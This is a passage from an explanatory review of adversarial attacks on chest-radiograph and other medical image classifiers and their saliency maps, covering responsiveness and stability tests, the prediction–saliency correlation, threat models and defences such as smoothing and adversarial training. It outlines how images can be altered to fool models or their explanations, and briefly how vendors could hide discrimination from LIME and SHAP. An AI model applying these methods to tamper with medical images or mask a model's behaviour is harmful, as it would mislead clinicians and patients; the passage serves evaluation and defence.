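In the responsiveness test, Zhang and colleagues tried to alter each radiograph so that the prediction reversed but the map stayed the same. For one radiograph that showed atelectasis, DenseNet-121 initially gave the condition a probability of 67.1%. After the alteration, the probability was 2%, although the radiograph looked the same and the maps still highlighted similar areas, with an SSIM above 0.76.

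The averages over the five findings show the same pattern. The table lists ResNet-152 first and DenseNet-121 second. Its last two columns are for the stability test.

| Method | AUC after attack on prediction | Similarity to original map | Stability test: similarity to original map | Stability test: similarity to target map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.03, 0.02 | 0.78, 0.77 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.94, 0.88 |
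| Gradient map × image | 0.05, 0.04 | 0.79, 0.78 | 0.54, 0.53 | 0.93, 0.93 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.02, 0.01 | 0.87, 0.83 | 0.51, 0.51 | 0.82, 0.88 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.02, 0.04 | 0.84, 0.88 | 0.47, 0.47 | 0.93, 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.05, 0.04 | 0.86, 0.76 | 0.32, 0.32 | 0.65, 0.65 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.05, 0.04 | 0.88, 0.78 | 0.38, 0.40 | 0.74, 0.89 |
| XRAI | 0.02, 0.04 | 0.87, 0.78 | 0.47, 0.48 | 0.85, 0.83 |

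The attack lowered the model's AUC to between 0.01 and 0.05, almost completely reversing its ranking of healthy and diseased images. Yet the saliency maps still had an SSIM of 0.76 to 0.88 with the original maps.

An adversarial image can make the network's prediction wrong while barely changing the saliency map. The map then gives false reassurance if the original looked right. A doctor who trusted the network because the map highlighted the lungs would see nearly the same highlighting beside the wrong prediction. If the original map already looked odd, the doctor might doubt the wrong prediction, but for a reason unrelated to the attack.

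The drop from 67.1% to 2% corresponds to a fall of about 4.6 in the raw score. If the network averages its feature maps as described earlier, the average value of the full class activation map must also fall by about 4.6. Grad-CAM can hide this fall because it sets negative cells to zero, as in the example with 2×2 grids, and rescaling can hide lower values across the whole map.

### Unchanged predictions with the heat in a corner

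For the stability test, Zhang and colleagues chose a target map containing only a square in the top right corner. They altered each radiograph to make its saliency map more like this target without changing the model's prediction. In one example, the predicted probability of atelectasis stayed at 58.1%, while the highlighted areas in the maps from all seven methods shifted towards the corner.

The average AUC stayed at 0.88 for every method and both networks. The new maps had an SSIM of only 0.32 to 0.54 with the originals and 0.65 to 0.94 with the target.

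The similarity to the target after the attack is hard to interpret because Zhang and colleagues don't report the similarity before it. The two may already have been fairly similar, since the target is blank except for the square and a gradient map is mostly dark with scattered bright points. Grad-CAM's maps matched the target least well, perhaps because its grid is too coarse to show a sharp square, but they also changed the most from the originals.

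Most of these predictions were as good as before, so the attack produces misplaced doubt. A radiologist might distrust a correct atelectasis flag because the map highlights an area outside the lungs. A developer who knows that networks have learned to recognise hospital markers might see a highlighted corner and look for a shortcut that the model never learned.

Comparing several saliency methods is not a reliable defence. Zhang and colleagues report that several methods can produce consistent maps for an altered image even though none of the maps is faithful to the prediction.

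### Brain scans and a commercial prototype

Zhang and colleagues repeated both tests with a ResNet-50 network that sorts brain tumours into types, using a collection of 7,022 MRI images. They reached similar conclusions, so the problem extends beyond chest radiographs and the first two networks.

They also tested a commercial vendor's research prototype without access to its design or weights. They made altered images that fooled three networks of their own and fed these images to the prototype. Across the four findings that the prototype shared with their networks, its average AUC fell by 8.6%, while the SSIM of its maps stayed above 0.88.

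This shows that an attacker can harm a product without access to its internals, but it is much weaker evidence about the product's maps. An 8.6% drop is small compared with the near-total reversal in the other two networks, so many of the prototype's predictions may have changed very little. If so, their maps should have stayed similar, and even a good saliency method would produce a high average SSIM. The individual cases that Zhang and colleagues show are stronger evidence, because the probabilities changed a lot and the maps only slightly. They report only the responsiveness test for the prototype.

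### The prediction–saliency correlation

Zhang and colleagues summarise each test with a number they call the prediction–saliency correlation (PSC). For each image *i*, they measure how much the attack changed the prediction, *a*ᵢ, and how much it changed the map, *b*ᵢ. The PSC is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two over all the images:

PSC = Σ(*a*ᵢ − *ā*)(*b*ᵢ − *b̄*) / √[Σ(*a*ᵢ − *ā*)² × Σ(*b*ᵢ − *b̄*)²]

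The letters with bars are averages. A PSC of 1 means the map changes rise in exact proportion to the prediction changes, and 0 means the two have no linear relationship. Zhang and colleagues count a value above 0.5 as high.

They measure both kinds of change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions *P* and *Q*:

JS(*P*, *Q*) = *H*((*P* + *Q*)/2) − [*H*(*P*) + *H*(*Q*)]/2, where *H*(*P*) = −Σ *P* log₂ *P*

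*H* is the entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and, with this logarithm, 1 for distributions that don't overlap. A 67.1% probability of atelectasis is a distribution over two outcomes, 0.671 for "present" and 0.329 for "absent". The drop to 2% gives a divergence of 0.40. For a map, the distribution is the share of the total heat in each pixel.

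The following invented example has four patients and three saliency methods.

| Patient | Change in prediction | Change in map A | Change in map B | Change in map C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.011 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.013 |
| **PSC** | | **0.99** | **0** | **1** |

Map A changes a lot when the prediction does, and its PSC is high. Map B hardly changes, and its small movements are unrelated to the prediction, so its PSC is 0. Map C hardly changes either, and a doctor would see the same picture before and after the attack. It still gets a perfect score, because its tiny changes follow the prediction exactly and the PSC ignores their size.

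In the real tests, the PSC was between 0.02 and 0.26 for responsiveness and between 0.01 and 0.13 for stability. One objection is that the attack makes these low values almost inevitable. In the responsiveness test, the search pushes every map change towards zero, so what remains may be little more than noise, as with map B. Map C shows that a low PSC isn't guaranteed, but nothing in the attack makes such a neat pattern likely.

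The objection is even stronger for the stability test, where the attack holds the prediction nearly fixed. Suppose the prediction changes by 0.001, 0.002, 0.002 and 0.001 for the four patients. A stable map might change by 0.01, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.02, while a map whose heat moves to the corner might change by 0.61, 0.61, 0.62 and 0.62. Both have a PSC of 0, so a buyer could not use it to tell them apart.

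The PSC values also look noisy. For Integrated Gradients, the attack on the prediction had similar effects on both networks, with AUCs of 0.02 and 0.04 and map similarities of 0.84 and 0.88, but the PSC was 0.04 for ResNet-152 and 0.25 for DenseNet-121. Zhang and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 0.12 to 0.38 for their highest PSC, so small differences in PSC don't justify choosing one saliency method over another.

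The objection applies to the correlation but not to the main finding. If a map were closely tied to the prediction, an attacker could not reverse the prediction while keeping the map the same. The search did both, as the AUC and SSIM show without any correlation. A PSC would be more informative for alterations that change the predictions by widely varying amounts and are not chosen for their effect on the maps.

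### Could the radiologists see the alterations?

Two readers, one with 15 years of experience in chest imaging and the other with two, each tried to pick out the altered image in 270 pairs of radiographs. Each pair consisted of an original and its altered version in random order. The readers had practised on another 150 pairs with the answers shown. The more experienced reader was right for 121 pairs (44.8%) and the other for 63 (23.3%).

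Guessing would give about 135 correct answers out of 270. The experienced reader's 121 is not clearly different from that, since guessing would give 121 or fewer about one time in twenty. The other reader's 63 is far too low to be bad luck. If that reader chose an image in every pair, 207 of the 270 choices (76.7%) were wrong, which suggests that the reader saw a difference but mistook the altered image for the original. Alternatively, the readers may have been allowed to decline to choose, and Zhang and colleagues may have counted those pairs as failures. In that case, 50% is not the right baseline.

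Neither reader reliably identified the altered image, but this does not show that the alterations are invisible. Zhang and colleagues suggest that experience may help readers spot alterations. The scores offer little support for this, because the experienced reader did no better than chance and two readers are too few to compare levels of experience.

The task was easier than real practice in one respect, because a radiologist in a hospital has no original to compare with. It also left out diagnosis with the help of the network's predictions and maps, which is the step that matters most for false reassurance, so the study doesn't show whether an altered map would change a reader's diagnosis.

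### Who would alter a medical image?

All of this is worst-case evidence. Zhang and colleagues define stability in terms of random changes to an image, but they test it with changes found by a computer search. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (2019), stress that such a pattern has almost no chance of arising by accident. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary noise, a repeated exposure or file compression would make a map stop matching its prediction. Measuring that requires ordinary changes, such as the faint random noise that Smilkov and colleagues used.

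A deliberate attack needs someone with a reason and an opportunity to alter the image. Finlayson and colleagues look for reasons mainly in the American billing system, where they put medical fraud at $250 billion. They imagine an insurer that pays for the removal of a mole only if a classifier labels it malignant. A dishonest clinic might first send pictures of other patients' moles, then alter the real pictures once the insurer checked that each one belonged to the right patient. They also imagine a company altering the post-treatment scans in a drug trial so that software measures a better result.

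These people already have the image, so they don't need to break into a hospital's computers, but others would. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) lists possible attack routes: tampering before the model receives the image, compromised image-processing systems, and changes to data in transit between systems.

In all of these cases the attacker wants to change the prediction. The map matters to them only if a person uses it as a check, and then they would want the false reassurance of the responsiveness test. It is harder to think of someone who would want a correct prediction with a strange map. A competitor might want this to discredit a product, but Finlayson and colleagues give no example of this kind.

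A vendor has a different motive, to make a poor model look good, and its complete access to the model means it doesn't need to alter any images. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes research showing that someone can train a model that discriminates between groups of people without its LIME and SHAP explanations revealing this. The method works because LIME and SHAP run the model on artificial inputs, such as images with hidden patches, and the model can behave differently on them. A dishonest vendor could also choose its best-looking maps for the brochure, which takes much less effort.

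The strongest attacks need the network's weights, but attackers can often succeed without them. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues attacked classifiers for diabetic eye disease, pneumothorax and melanoma, and succeeded both with and without full access. They argue that medical systems are unusually vulnerable because most developers start from the same few networks, trained on everyday photographs. Radiographs are also highly standardised, so an alteration doesn't have to work under different lighting or from different angles, as one on a road sign would.

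*Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) supports the first argument. In its experiments, the attacker designs the alteration on a stand-in network and uses it against the target. These attacks could succeed far more often when the networks had first been trained on everyday photographs, even if the stand-in and the target had different designs. The 8.6% drop in the commercial prototype could therefore be larger with a stand-in that resembles the product more closely.

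In 2019 Finlayson and colleagues wrote that no one had yet found a sophisticated adversarial attack in health care. Pal and colleagues still describe malicious use as a theoretical possibility. Neither statement rules out undetected attacks, but a hospital choosing a product today has much better evidence that maps mislead on unaltered images than that anyone has manipulated a map.

Finlayson and colleagues propose a safeguard that does not depend on saliency maps. The scanner or camera would compute a digital fingerprint, or hash, of each image at capture, and the hospital would store the hash securely. If the image that reaches the model has a different hash, the file has changed. The safeguard would not stop a person who controls the camera, because turning an image to a carefully chosen angle can be enough to fool a classifier, and a dermatologist may hold the camera at any angle.

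### What newer attacks add

Work from 2025 and 2026 makes some attacks more realistic, though not always for medical saliency maps. Pal and colleagues used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to redraw each radiograph instead of adding noise to it. The generator works from the original image and a short text prompt that contains one invented word. The attack adjusts the text encoder's representation of the prompt until the redrawn radiograph fools the classifier, without changing the generator or the classifier. It lowered a DenseNet's AUC for atelectasis from 0.79 to 0.39.

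A clinician's reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the redrawn atelectasis images, so most of them are convincing examples of network error. For images with several possible diseases, it stayed the same for only 73.8%. In the remaining quarter, the generator may have changed the visible signs of disease, so the network's new answer may not have been a mistake. Pal and colleagues used the classifier's internal gradients, so their attack needs full access to the classifier. They did not examine saliency maps, and it is still unknown whether the maps would change along with the predictions.

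Two other studies attack the maps directly. *eXIAA* (2025) disrupts them without access to the model's internals and without changing the classification much. The attack takes an image from the class that the model ranks second and uses that image's explanation to alter the original photograph. It worked on gradient maps, Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP, in tests with two networks and everyday photographs. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) steers CLIP's maps towards a chosen target without changing its predictions, and the attacker needs only partial knowledge of the model. Neither result proves that these attacks would work on a hospital's radiograph classifier, but together they weaken the argument that a vendor can protect its maps by keeping the network secret.

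Defences have improved too. In *Secure Diagnostics*, Najafi, Pashanejad and colleagues (2025) found that an attack reduced a standard network's accuracy on fracture radiographs from 93% to 0%, while networks built to resist such attacks kept 69% to 87%. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method that detects altered radiology images by altering them again and comparing the predictions. It reports unusually high detection rates against attackers with full access and claims that attackers cannot adapt to the method, which is a bold claim because Ma and colleagues note that newer attacks have wholly or partly defeated most earlier defences.

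A detector that relies on predictions may miss an attack that changes only the map. To guard against both false reassurance and misplaced doubt, a hospital would have to test the detector on images altered to change the prediction and on images altered to change only the map.

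## Why map and prediction come apart, and which remedies help

An attacker can change a saliency map and a prediction separately because the two often measure different things. The prediction is the network's score for one image. A gradient map shows the slopes of that score, meaning how it would respond to tiny changes in the image. Either can change a lot with little or no change in the other.

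### A slope that flips while the score stands still

An invented network with only two pixels is enough to show this. Its score is

*f* = *x*₁ + 0.01·sin(100·*x*₂)

The sine term shifts the score by at most 0.01 in either direction, so the score depends almost entirely on *x*₁. The slope for *x*₁ is always 1, and the slope for *x*₂ is cos(100·*x*₂). In the table, *x*₁ stays at 1 and *x*₂ changes slightly.

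| | *x*₂ = 0 | *x*₂ = 0.0157 | *x*₂ = 0.0314 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score *f* | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Slope for *x*₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Slope for *x*₂ | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Gradient map without signs | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Moving *x*₂ by 0.031 takes the score's slope in *x*₂ from 1 to −1, while the score itself changes by at most 0.01 along the way. The usual gradient map drops the sign, so it looks the same at both ends. Halfway, where the slope is 0, the second pixel in the map is completely dark, though it started as bright as the first. If 0 is black and 1 is white in the input image, that half step is about 4 of the 255 steps between them in an ordinary image file.

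All three maps give the slopes correctly, but they mislead because people assume that the hotter a pixel is on the map, the more it matters to the prediction. At *x*₂ = 0, the two pixels look equally important, although the second can hardly affect the score. If that pixel were on the patient's shoulder, a radiologist might doubt a prediction that depends almost entirely on the lung.

In the same network, the prediction can also change while the map stays the same. Raising *x*₁ from 1 to 3 raises the score by 2 but leaves both slopes unchanged. Any network that is a plain weighted sum behaves this way, because its gradient map consists of the weights and doesn't depend on the image.

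When an image has many pixels, an attacker needs to change each one only slightly. Suppose a model scores a 320×320 radiograph with a weighted sum whose weights have an average size of 0.005. Shifting each of the 102,400 pixels by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 102,400 × 0.005 × 0.01, or about 5.1. That is enough to reverse a prediction as sharply as Zhang and colleagues did in their atelectasis example, but the gradient map would be the same before and after.

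Integrated Gradients handles the ripple better because it adds up the slopes along a path from a baseline to the image, which recovers the change in the score. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an image of (1, 0.0157), it assigns 1 to the first pixel and 0.01 to the second, exactly what each contributed to the score of 1.01.

### Curvature in deep networks

Real networks are not weighted sums, and their slopes change from image to image. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, estimate how much a small alteration *δ* changes the slopes:

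slopes at (*x* + *δ*) − slopes at *x* ≈ *Hδ*

*H* is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that gives the rate at which each slope changes as each pixel changes. In the two-pixel network at *x*₂ = 0.0157, the second derivative for *x*₂ is −100, so a step of 0.01 in *x*₂ should change the slope by about −1. The slope actually changes by −0.84, while the score changes by only −0.005.

Ghorbani and colleagues argue that images are especially vulnerable because they have so many pixels, whose small effects on the gradient can add up. Consistent with this, they found that the maps of very small photographs were harder to disturb than those of larger ones.

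They also examined whether an attack on the map must disturb the prediction. In a very simple network it must, because the alteration that changes the slopes most also changes the score most. In deeper networks, the direction that most changes the slopes can be at right angles to the one that most changes the score. An attacker can then change the map while keeping the prediction the same, or change the prediction while keeping the map the same.

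Their experiments used 512 photographs that a network had classified correctly. One attack moved the map's highlight from a truck to a cloud above it without changing the label. Even random noise, which raised or lowered each pixel by 8 of 255 steps, left less than 30% overlap between the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after. This figure overstates the visible damage, because the maps mostly kept their overall shape. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack, as the ripple example would suggest, but the attacks worked on it too.

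Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the network is fragile, not the saliency methods, because a gradient map correctly describes the network at both the original and the altered image. If they are right, engineers can steady the map either by making the network less fragile or by replacing the gradient at a single point with something that varies less.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, describe the same problem geometrically. All the images with exactly the same score form a surface, much as all the places at the same height form a contour line on a hiking map. The gradient points straight uphill, at right angles to the contour. On a smooth hillside, a walker who follows a contour finds that the uphill direction changes slowly. On crumpled ground it can swing round within a few steps, although the walker's height never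 changes. Dombrowski and colleagues proved a limit on the swing:

change in gradient direction ≤ sharpest curvature nearby × distance walked along the surface

The distance between two points along a crumpled surface can be much longer than the straight line between them, so two nearly identical images may be far apart when measured along the surface. The limit is also only an upper bound, and it doesn't help for most networks because they contain ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. ReLUs put sharp kinks in the surface, where the curvature is infinite.

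Dombrowski and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog so that its saliency map matched that of a cat image. They tested this kind of attack on six saliency methods, with 100 images each, and every classification stayed the same. They report comparable results for DenseNet-121. The proof covers only gradient maps, but the attacks also worked on methods that pass shares of the score backwards through the network, so curvature is probably a problem for those methods too.

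Another reason good predictions don't guarantee meaningful slopes is that real radiographs are a tiny fraction of all possible arrangements of pixels. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) uses a theorem from geometry to show that a network's slopes in directions that lead away from realistic images can take any value without affecting its scores on realistic ones. Suppose a corner pixel *x*₃ is black (0) on every film. The scores *x*₁ and *x*₁ + 5*x*₃ then agree for every patient, so no accuracy test on real films could tell the two networks apart, but the gradient map of the second is hottest in the corner. That heat correctly shows the slope, even though the corner pixel contributes nothing to any patient's score.

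### Ten methods on medical images

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues measured how much attacks on medical images change their saliency maps. They trained four convolutional networks and four vision transformers on skin lesions, retinal scans and children's chest radiographs. They tested eight saliency methods on the convolutional networks and two on the transformers. For each method, they altered 100 images to lower the saliency of the pixels that had scored highest, without changing the predicted class. No pixel value changed by more than 2 of 255 steps.

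Across the networks and datasets, the average SSIM between the old and new maps ranged from 0.27 to 0.45 for plain gradient maps and from 0.62 to 0.93 for SmoothGrad. Grad-CAM scored 0.33 to 0.65, so its coarse grid did not stop its maps from changing. On the transformers, AttnLRP scored 0.53 to 1.00, while LibraGrad, which corrects how gradients flow back through the network, scored only 0.27 to 0.59. On chest radiographs with the same ViT network, AttnLRP scored 0.92 and LibraGrad 0.27, so the choice of saliency method can make a large difference even on the same network.

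These attacks kept the predicted class the same but let its score change. If the probability of pneumonia falls from 0.95 to 0.55, the label is still "pneumonia", but a good map might reasonably change. Some of the change that Repetto and colleagues count as instability may therefore be a proper response to a less certain prediction. Dombrowski and colleagues also kept the scores nearly constant, so their results are stronger evidence that a map can change when the prediction barely does, but those results come from everyday photographs.

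The ranking of the methods also depends on the measure. Besides SSIM, Repetto and colleagues used an agreement score that blurs both maps slightly and then compares how the heat is distributed, so heat that moves to a neighbouring pixel lowers the score only a little. On chest radiographs with DenseNet-121, SmoothGrad scored much higher than the plain gradient map on SSIM (0.74 compared with 0.32) but slightly lower on the agreement score (0.69 compared with 0.75), so a vendor that reports only one similarity measure may have chosen the one that makes its maps look better.

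### Lower contrast and JPEG compression

Medical images can change without an attack, since scanners differ in contrast and software may compress files to save space. Repetto and colleagues applied both kinds of change to all their test images, using a published collection of simulated image faults. The table gives the average SSIM between the maps before and after each change for the chest radiographs. The last row is for ViT and the others are for DenseNet-121. Grad-CAM++ is a version of Grad-CAM that weights the gradients differently.

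| Method | Deliberate attack | Lower contrast | JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| AttnLRP | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.77 |

Compression disturbed the plain gradient map and Integrated Gradients even more than the attack did, so maps can change for reasons unrelated to the patient or an attack. This doesn't show that compression is more dangerous than an attacker, because the attack could change each pixel only very slightly. Grad-CAM held up badly against the attack but was among the steadiest methods when the contrast fell.

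The contrast results are the easiest to interpret because DenseNet-121's accuracy barely changed (95% on the original images and 96% on the altered ones). JPEG compression lowered its accuracy to 89%, so some of the maps changed along with the predictions. VGG16, another convolutional network, is a better test of compression. Its accuracy was 95% before and 96% after, yet the average SSIM was 0.64 for Grad-CAM and 0.35 for the plain gradient map. Some individual predictions may have changed, but too few to explain such low averages. Repetto and colleagues also tried speckle noise, but it cut DenseNet-121's accuracy to 73%, so it is a poor test of whether maps change when predictions stay the same.

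When the map changes but the prediction doesn't, doctors will probably doubt the prediction without good reason. If a hospital's software compresses a film before sending it to another department, the score may stay the same while the highlighted area moves, and two doctors looking at the same patient may see different maps. How often this happens depends on the hospital's settings, which may degrade images less than the simulated faults do. The hospital can easily check by saving some ordinary films at the compression level it uses and computing the maps again.

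### Smoothing the map

SmoothGrad can remedy ripples by averaging the gradient over many noisy copies of the image. In the two-pixel network, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 shrinks the average slope for *x*₂ to about 1% of its peak and leaves the slope for *x*₁ at 1. The smoothed map is steady and correctly shows that *x*₁ matters far more.

Dombrowski and colleagues propose a cheaper version called β-smoothing. To compute the map, the software replaces each ReLU in the network with a rounded curve called a softplus:

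softplus(*x*) = (1/*β*)·log(1 + e^(*βx*))

A large *β* almost preserves the original kink, which becomes a gentle bend as *β* shrinks. The limit on how far the gradient direction can swing is proportional to *β*, so a lower *β* guarantees a steadier map. On altered images, lowering *β* brought back the original map. For a network with a single layer, β-smoothing is provably equal to SmoothGrad with a particular kind of noise and infinitely many noisy copies of the image. β-smoothing needs only one pass forwards and backwards through the network, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can still target the smoothed map directly, though this is much harder.

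The prediction, however, still comes from the original network, while the map describes a smoothed version of it. If the two networks use the image similarly, the smoothed map may be a better guide than the raw slopes. But if the original network relies on fine detail that the smoothing removes, the map won't show the reason for the prediction.

A larger version of the ripple example shows how that could produce false reassurance. Give the network 1,000 rippling pixels instead of one:

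*z* = *x*₁ + 0.01·[sin(100·*x*₂) + … + sin(100·*x*₁₀₀₁)]

With *x*₁ at 1 and the other pixels at 0, the raw score is 1 and the probability is 0.73. An attacker then lowers each of the other 1,000 pixels by 0.0157. Each change takes 0.01 off the score, so the score falls to −9 and the probability to about 0.0001. The SmoothGrad map shows one bright pixel, *x*₁, and almost nothing else, both before and after the attack. In the plain gradient map, 1,000 pixels would have gone from bright to dark. The smoothed map is stable because smoothing discards the part of the network that the attacker used.

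Real networks may not fail in exactly this way, but SmoothGrad did badly on responsiveness when Zhang and colleagues attacked chest radiograph classifiers, because its maps changed little when the attacks reversed the predictions. On one of the two networks, it also had the lowest prediction–saliency correlation for responsiveness of the seven methods, although that score is too noisy to be strong evidence.

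The stability of SmoothGrad maps depends on the attack. When Zhang and colleagues shifted the highlighted area towards a corner, SmoothGrad maps were barely more stable than plain gradient maps. Repetto and colleagues had tried only to lower the saliency of the highest-scoring pixels, which SmoothGrad may resist more easily.

High stability is weak evidence that a saliency map is faithful. A map that is the same for every patient has a perfect stability score, because no attack, compression or change of contrast can alter it. Arun and colleagues used such a map for comparison, the average of earlier markings, and only one of their eight saliency methods located disease better. A stability score is therefore useful only alongside evidence that the map changes when the prediction does. Repetto and colleagues did not test that, so AttnLRP's high scores don't establish that its maps are faithful.

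### Training the network on altered images

Adversarial training works on the network instead of the map. At each step of training, the software searches for the small alteration that most damages the current network's answer, then adjusts the weights to improve the answer on the altered image. In symbols, it looks for the weights *θ* that solve

min over *θ* of the average of [max over small *δ* of *L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*; *θ*)]

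Here *L* is the loss, a penalty for wrong answers, and *y* is the correct label. The method was designed to protect predictions, but it also changes the gradient maps, for a reason that Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, set out. If each pixel may change by up to *ε*, the worst alteration raises the loss by roughly

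*ε* × Σ |∂*L*/∂*x*ᵢ|

Training the network to withstand such alterations therefore keeps the sum of the absolute slopes small. A penalty on this sum tends to push many slopes almost to zero and leave a few large, so the map becomes mostly dark with a few bright areas. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) attributes the sparse maps to the same kind of implicit penalty.

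This could make a gradient map more faithful. In the two-pixel network, this training would tend to flatten the ripple, because the ripple adds slope without helping the prediction. The slopes would then match the effect of larger changes, and the map would show *x*₁ alone. But the penalty doesn't require the remaining bright areas to lie on disease. A hospital's marker is a large shape with strong contrast, so faint alterations can't hide it, and training wouldn't push the network to stop using it. The map would then show a sharp spot on the marker, or on other features the network still used.

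Adversarial training also produces a different network, so a sharper map from the new network is no evidence of how the original network made its predictions. A hospital also has to test the new network's accuracy from the beginning.

### Sharper maps of skin lesions

Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 on only 2,400 images to distinguish melanoma from two harmless kinds of skin lesion. After adversarial training, the gradient maps were visibly sharper and lay mostly on the lesion. In one melanoma, the Integrated Gradients map highlighted areas where the colour varied, which dermatologists also treat as a warning sign.

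They judged the maps by eye and showed only images that the network had classified correctly. Moderate alterations during training gave maps that followed the lesion, while the strongest began to add noise. Choosing the strength that gives the most attractive maps selects for plausibility and may not improve the network.

Some maps still highlighted hairs or dark regions of the image, which may or may not have influenced the network. Margeloiu and colleagues considered the existing numerical tests unsuitable because those tests alter the image and so make less sense for a network trained to resist alterations. Their concern is fair for faint changes, but removing a hair or covering a dark corner is a large change and would still show whether the prediction depends on it. Without such a test, they established only that the maps looked better. They also warn that the maps could make doctors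 overconfident.

### Radiologists' ratings and dual batch normalisation

Han and colleagues provide much better evidence on how experts judge the maps. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 191,027 chest radiographs from CheXpert and on smaller collections of knee MRI and lung CT images. Six radiologists each rated maps for 100 images per collection on a scale from 0 (unrelated to the disease) to 5 (clearly and unambiguously on it).

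Han and colleagues also tried adversarial training with dual batch normalisation. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the internal values of each batch of training images. Altered images produce different internal values from ordinary ones, so using a single set of these layers for both is a compromise. Dual batch normalisation uses one set for ordinary images and another for altered ones, and the network's other weights are the same for both.

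| Mean rating, 0 to 5 | Chest radiographs | Knee MRI | Lung CT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Adversarial training | 2.20 | 0.74 | 2.32 |
| Adversarial training with dual batch normalisation | 2.69 | 2.17 | 2.50 |

The improvement is large, and more varied training images alone don't explain it. When Han and colleagues trained with random noise instead of adversarial alterations, a radiologist rated the chest maps 1.14 and 1.35 for two noise levels, compared with 2.14 for adversarial training. Even the best average in the table, 2.69, falls between "doubtful moderate-degree" and "definite partial" correlation on their scale. The comparison also uses a weak baseline, because plain gradient maps are speckled and hard to read. Han and colleagues did not compare the new maps with Grad-CAM, which hospitals are more likely to see.

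The ratings measure only plausibility, meaning whether the highlighted area matches the disease. If a network relied on a chest tube, its map could get a high rating for highlighting the collapsed lung around the tube and a low rating for correctly highlighting the tube itself.

How Han and colleagues computed the maps raises another difficulty. They used the gradient of the loss, which depends on the correct label, and a doctor doesn't have that label for a new patient. For a single finding this makes little difference, because the loss gradient has the same pattern as the score gradient. For several findings at once, the map is a sum:

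∂*L*/∂*x*ᵢ = Σ (*p* − *y*) × ∂*z*/∂*x*ᵢ

The sum runs over the findings, and *y* is 1 if the finding is present and 0 otherwise. Findings on which the network is badly wrong get the most weight. If the network gives fluid around the lung a probability of 0.9 and atelectasis 0.2, and both are present, atelectasis counts eight times as much as the fluid. Such a map may lead a radiologist to the disease partly because the calculation uses the correct labels. All three kinds of network had this advantage, so it can't easily explain the differences between them. But the labels aren't available in clinical use, so maps there may be less helpful than the ratings suggest.

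In most earlier work, adversarial training made predictions on ordinary images worse, but Han and colleagues found no significant difference in AUC between ordinary training and adversarial training with dual batch normalisation. With a single set of normalisation layers, the AUC fell clearly on the two small collections. On 22,433 NIH radiographs from outside the training data, the network with dual batch normalisation nearly matched the ordinary one but did slightly worse for enlarged hearts, oedema and atelectasis. It was also weak on pneumonia in the CheXpert images, perhaps because only 2.4% of them showed it. A hospital might accept a small loss of accuracy for protection against attacks, but the loss is harder to justify for more attractive maps, since Han and colleagues say it is still an open question whether the maps improve diagnosis.

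### Smaller networks

If curvature causes the problem, a simpler network might avoid some of it without special training. *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness* (Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues, 2022) compared a plain five-layer convolutional network with four ResNets of up to 50 layers. On ordinary chest radiographs, the small network and ResNet-50 were almost equally accurate, at 96.4% and 96.9%. Under a strong attack, the small network's accuracy fell to 88.4% and ResNet-50's fell to 0.8%.

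The small network's maps were more concentrated on the areas of interest and changed little under attack, which is desirable because its predictions also changed little. Some of ResNet-50's maps barely changed either, even though the attack made nearly all its predictions on chest radiographs wrong. Someone who judged the networks only by how stable their maps were might have approved of both.

The apparent link between robustness and good-looking maps no longer held after adversarial training. Among the ResNets that Rodriguez and colleagues trained this way, the 8-layer version withstood attacks better than the 50-layer one on chest radiographs (82.1% compared with 61.1%) and on skin images (82.4% compared with 74.9%). Yet the 50-layer network's maps were more concentrated on the areas of interest, so choosing between the two by their maps would have meant choosing the less robust network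 for both datasets.

Rodriguez and colleagues judged the maps by eye and inferred from the highlighted areas which features the networks had learned, but they did not check this by removing those features. Their advice to choose the smallest network that performs well is based on the strong accuracy figures and does not depend on the maps.

### Finding fractures

Najafi and colleagues measured localisation in their fracture study instead of judging it by eye. They retrained only the final layer of six networks on bone radiographs. Other researchers had trained five of these networks to resist attacks on everyday photographs, and the sixth was an ordinary network. Orthopaedic surgeons marked the important points on 69 images of fractures, and the researchers counted how many of these points fell in the hottest part of each map.

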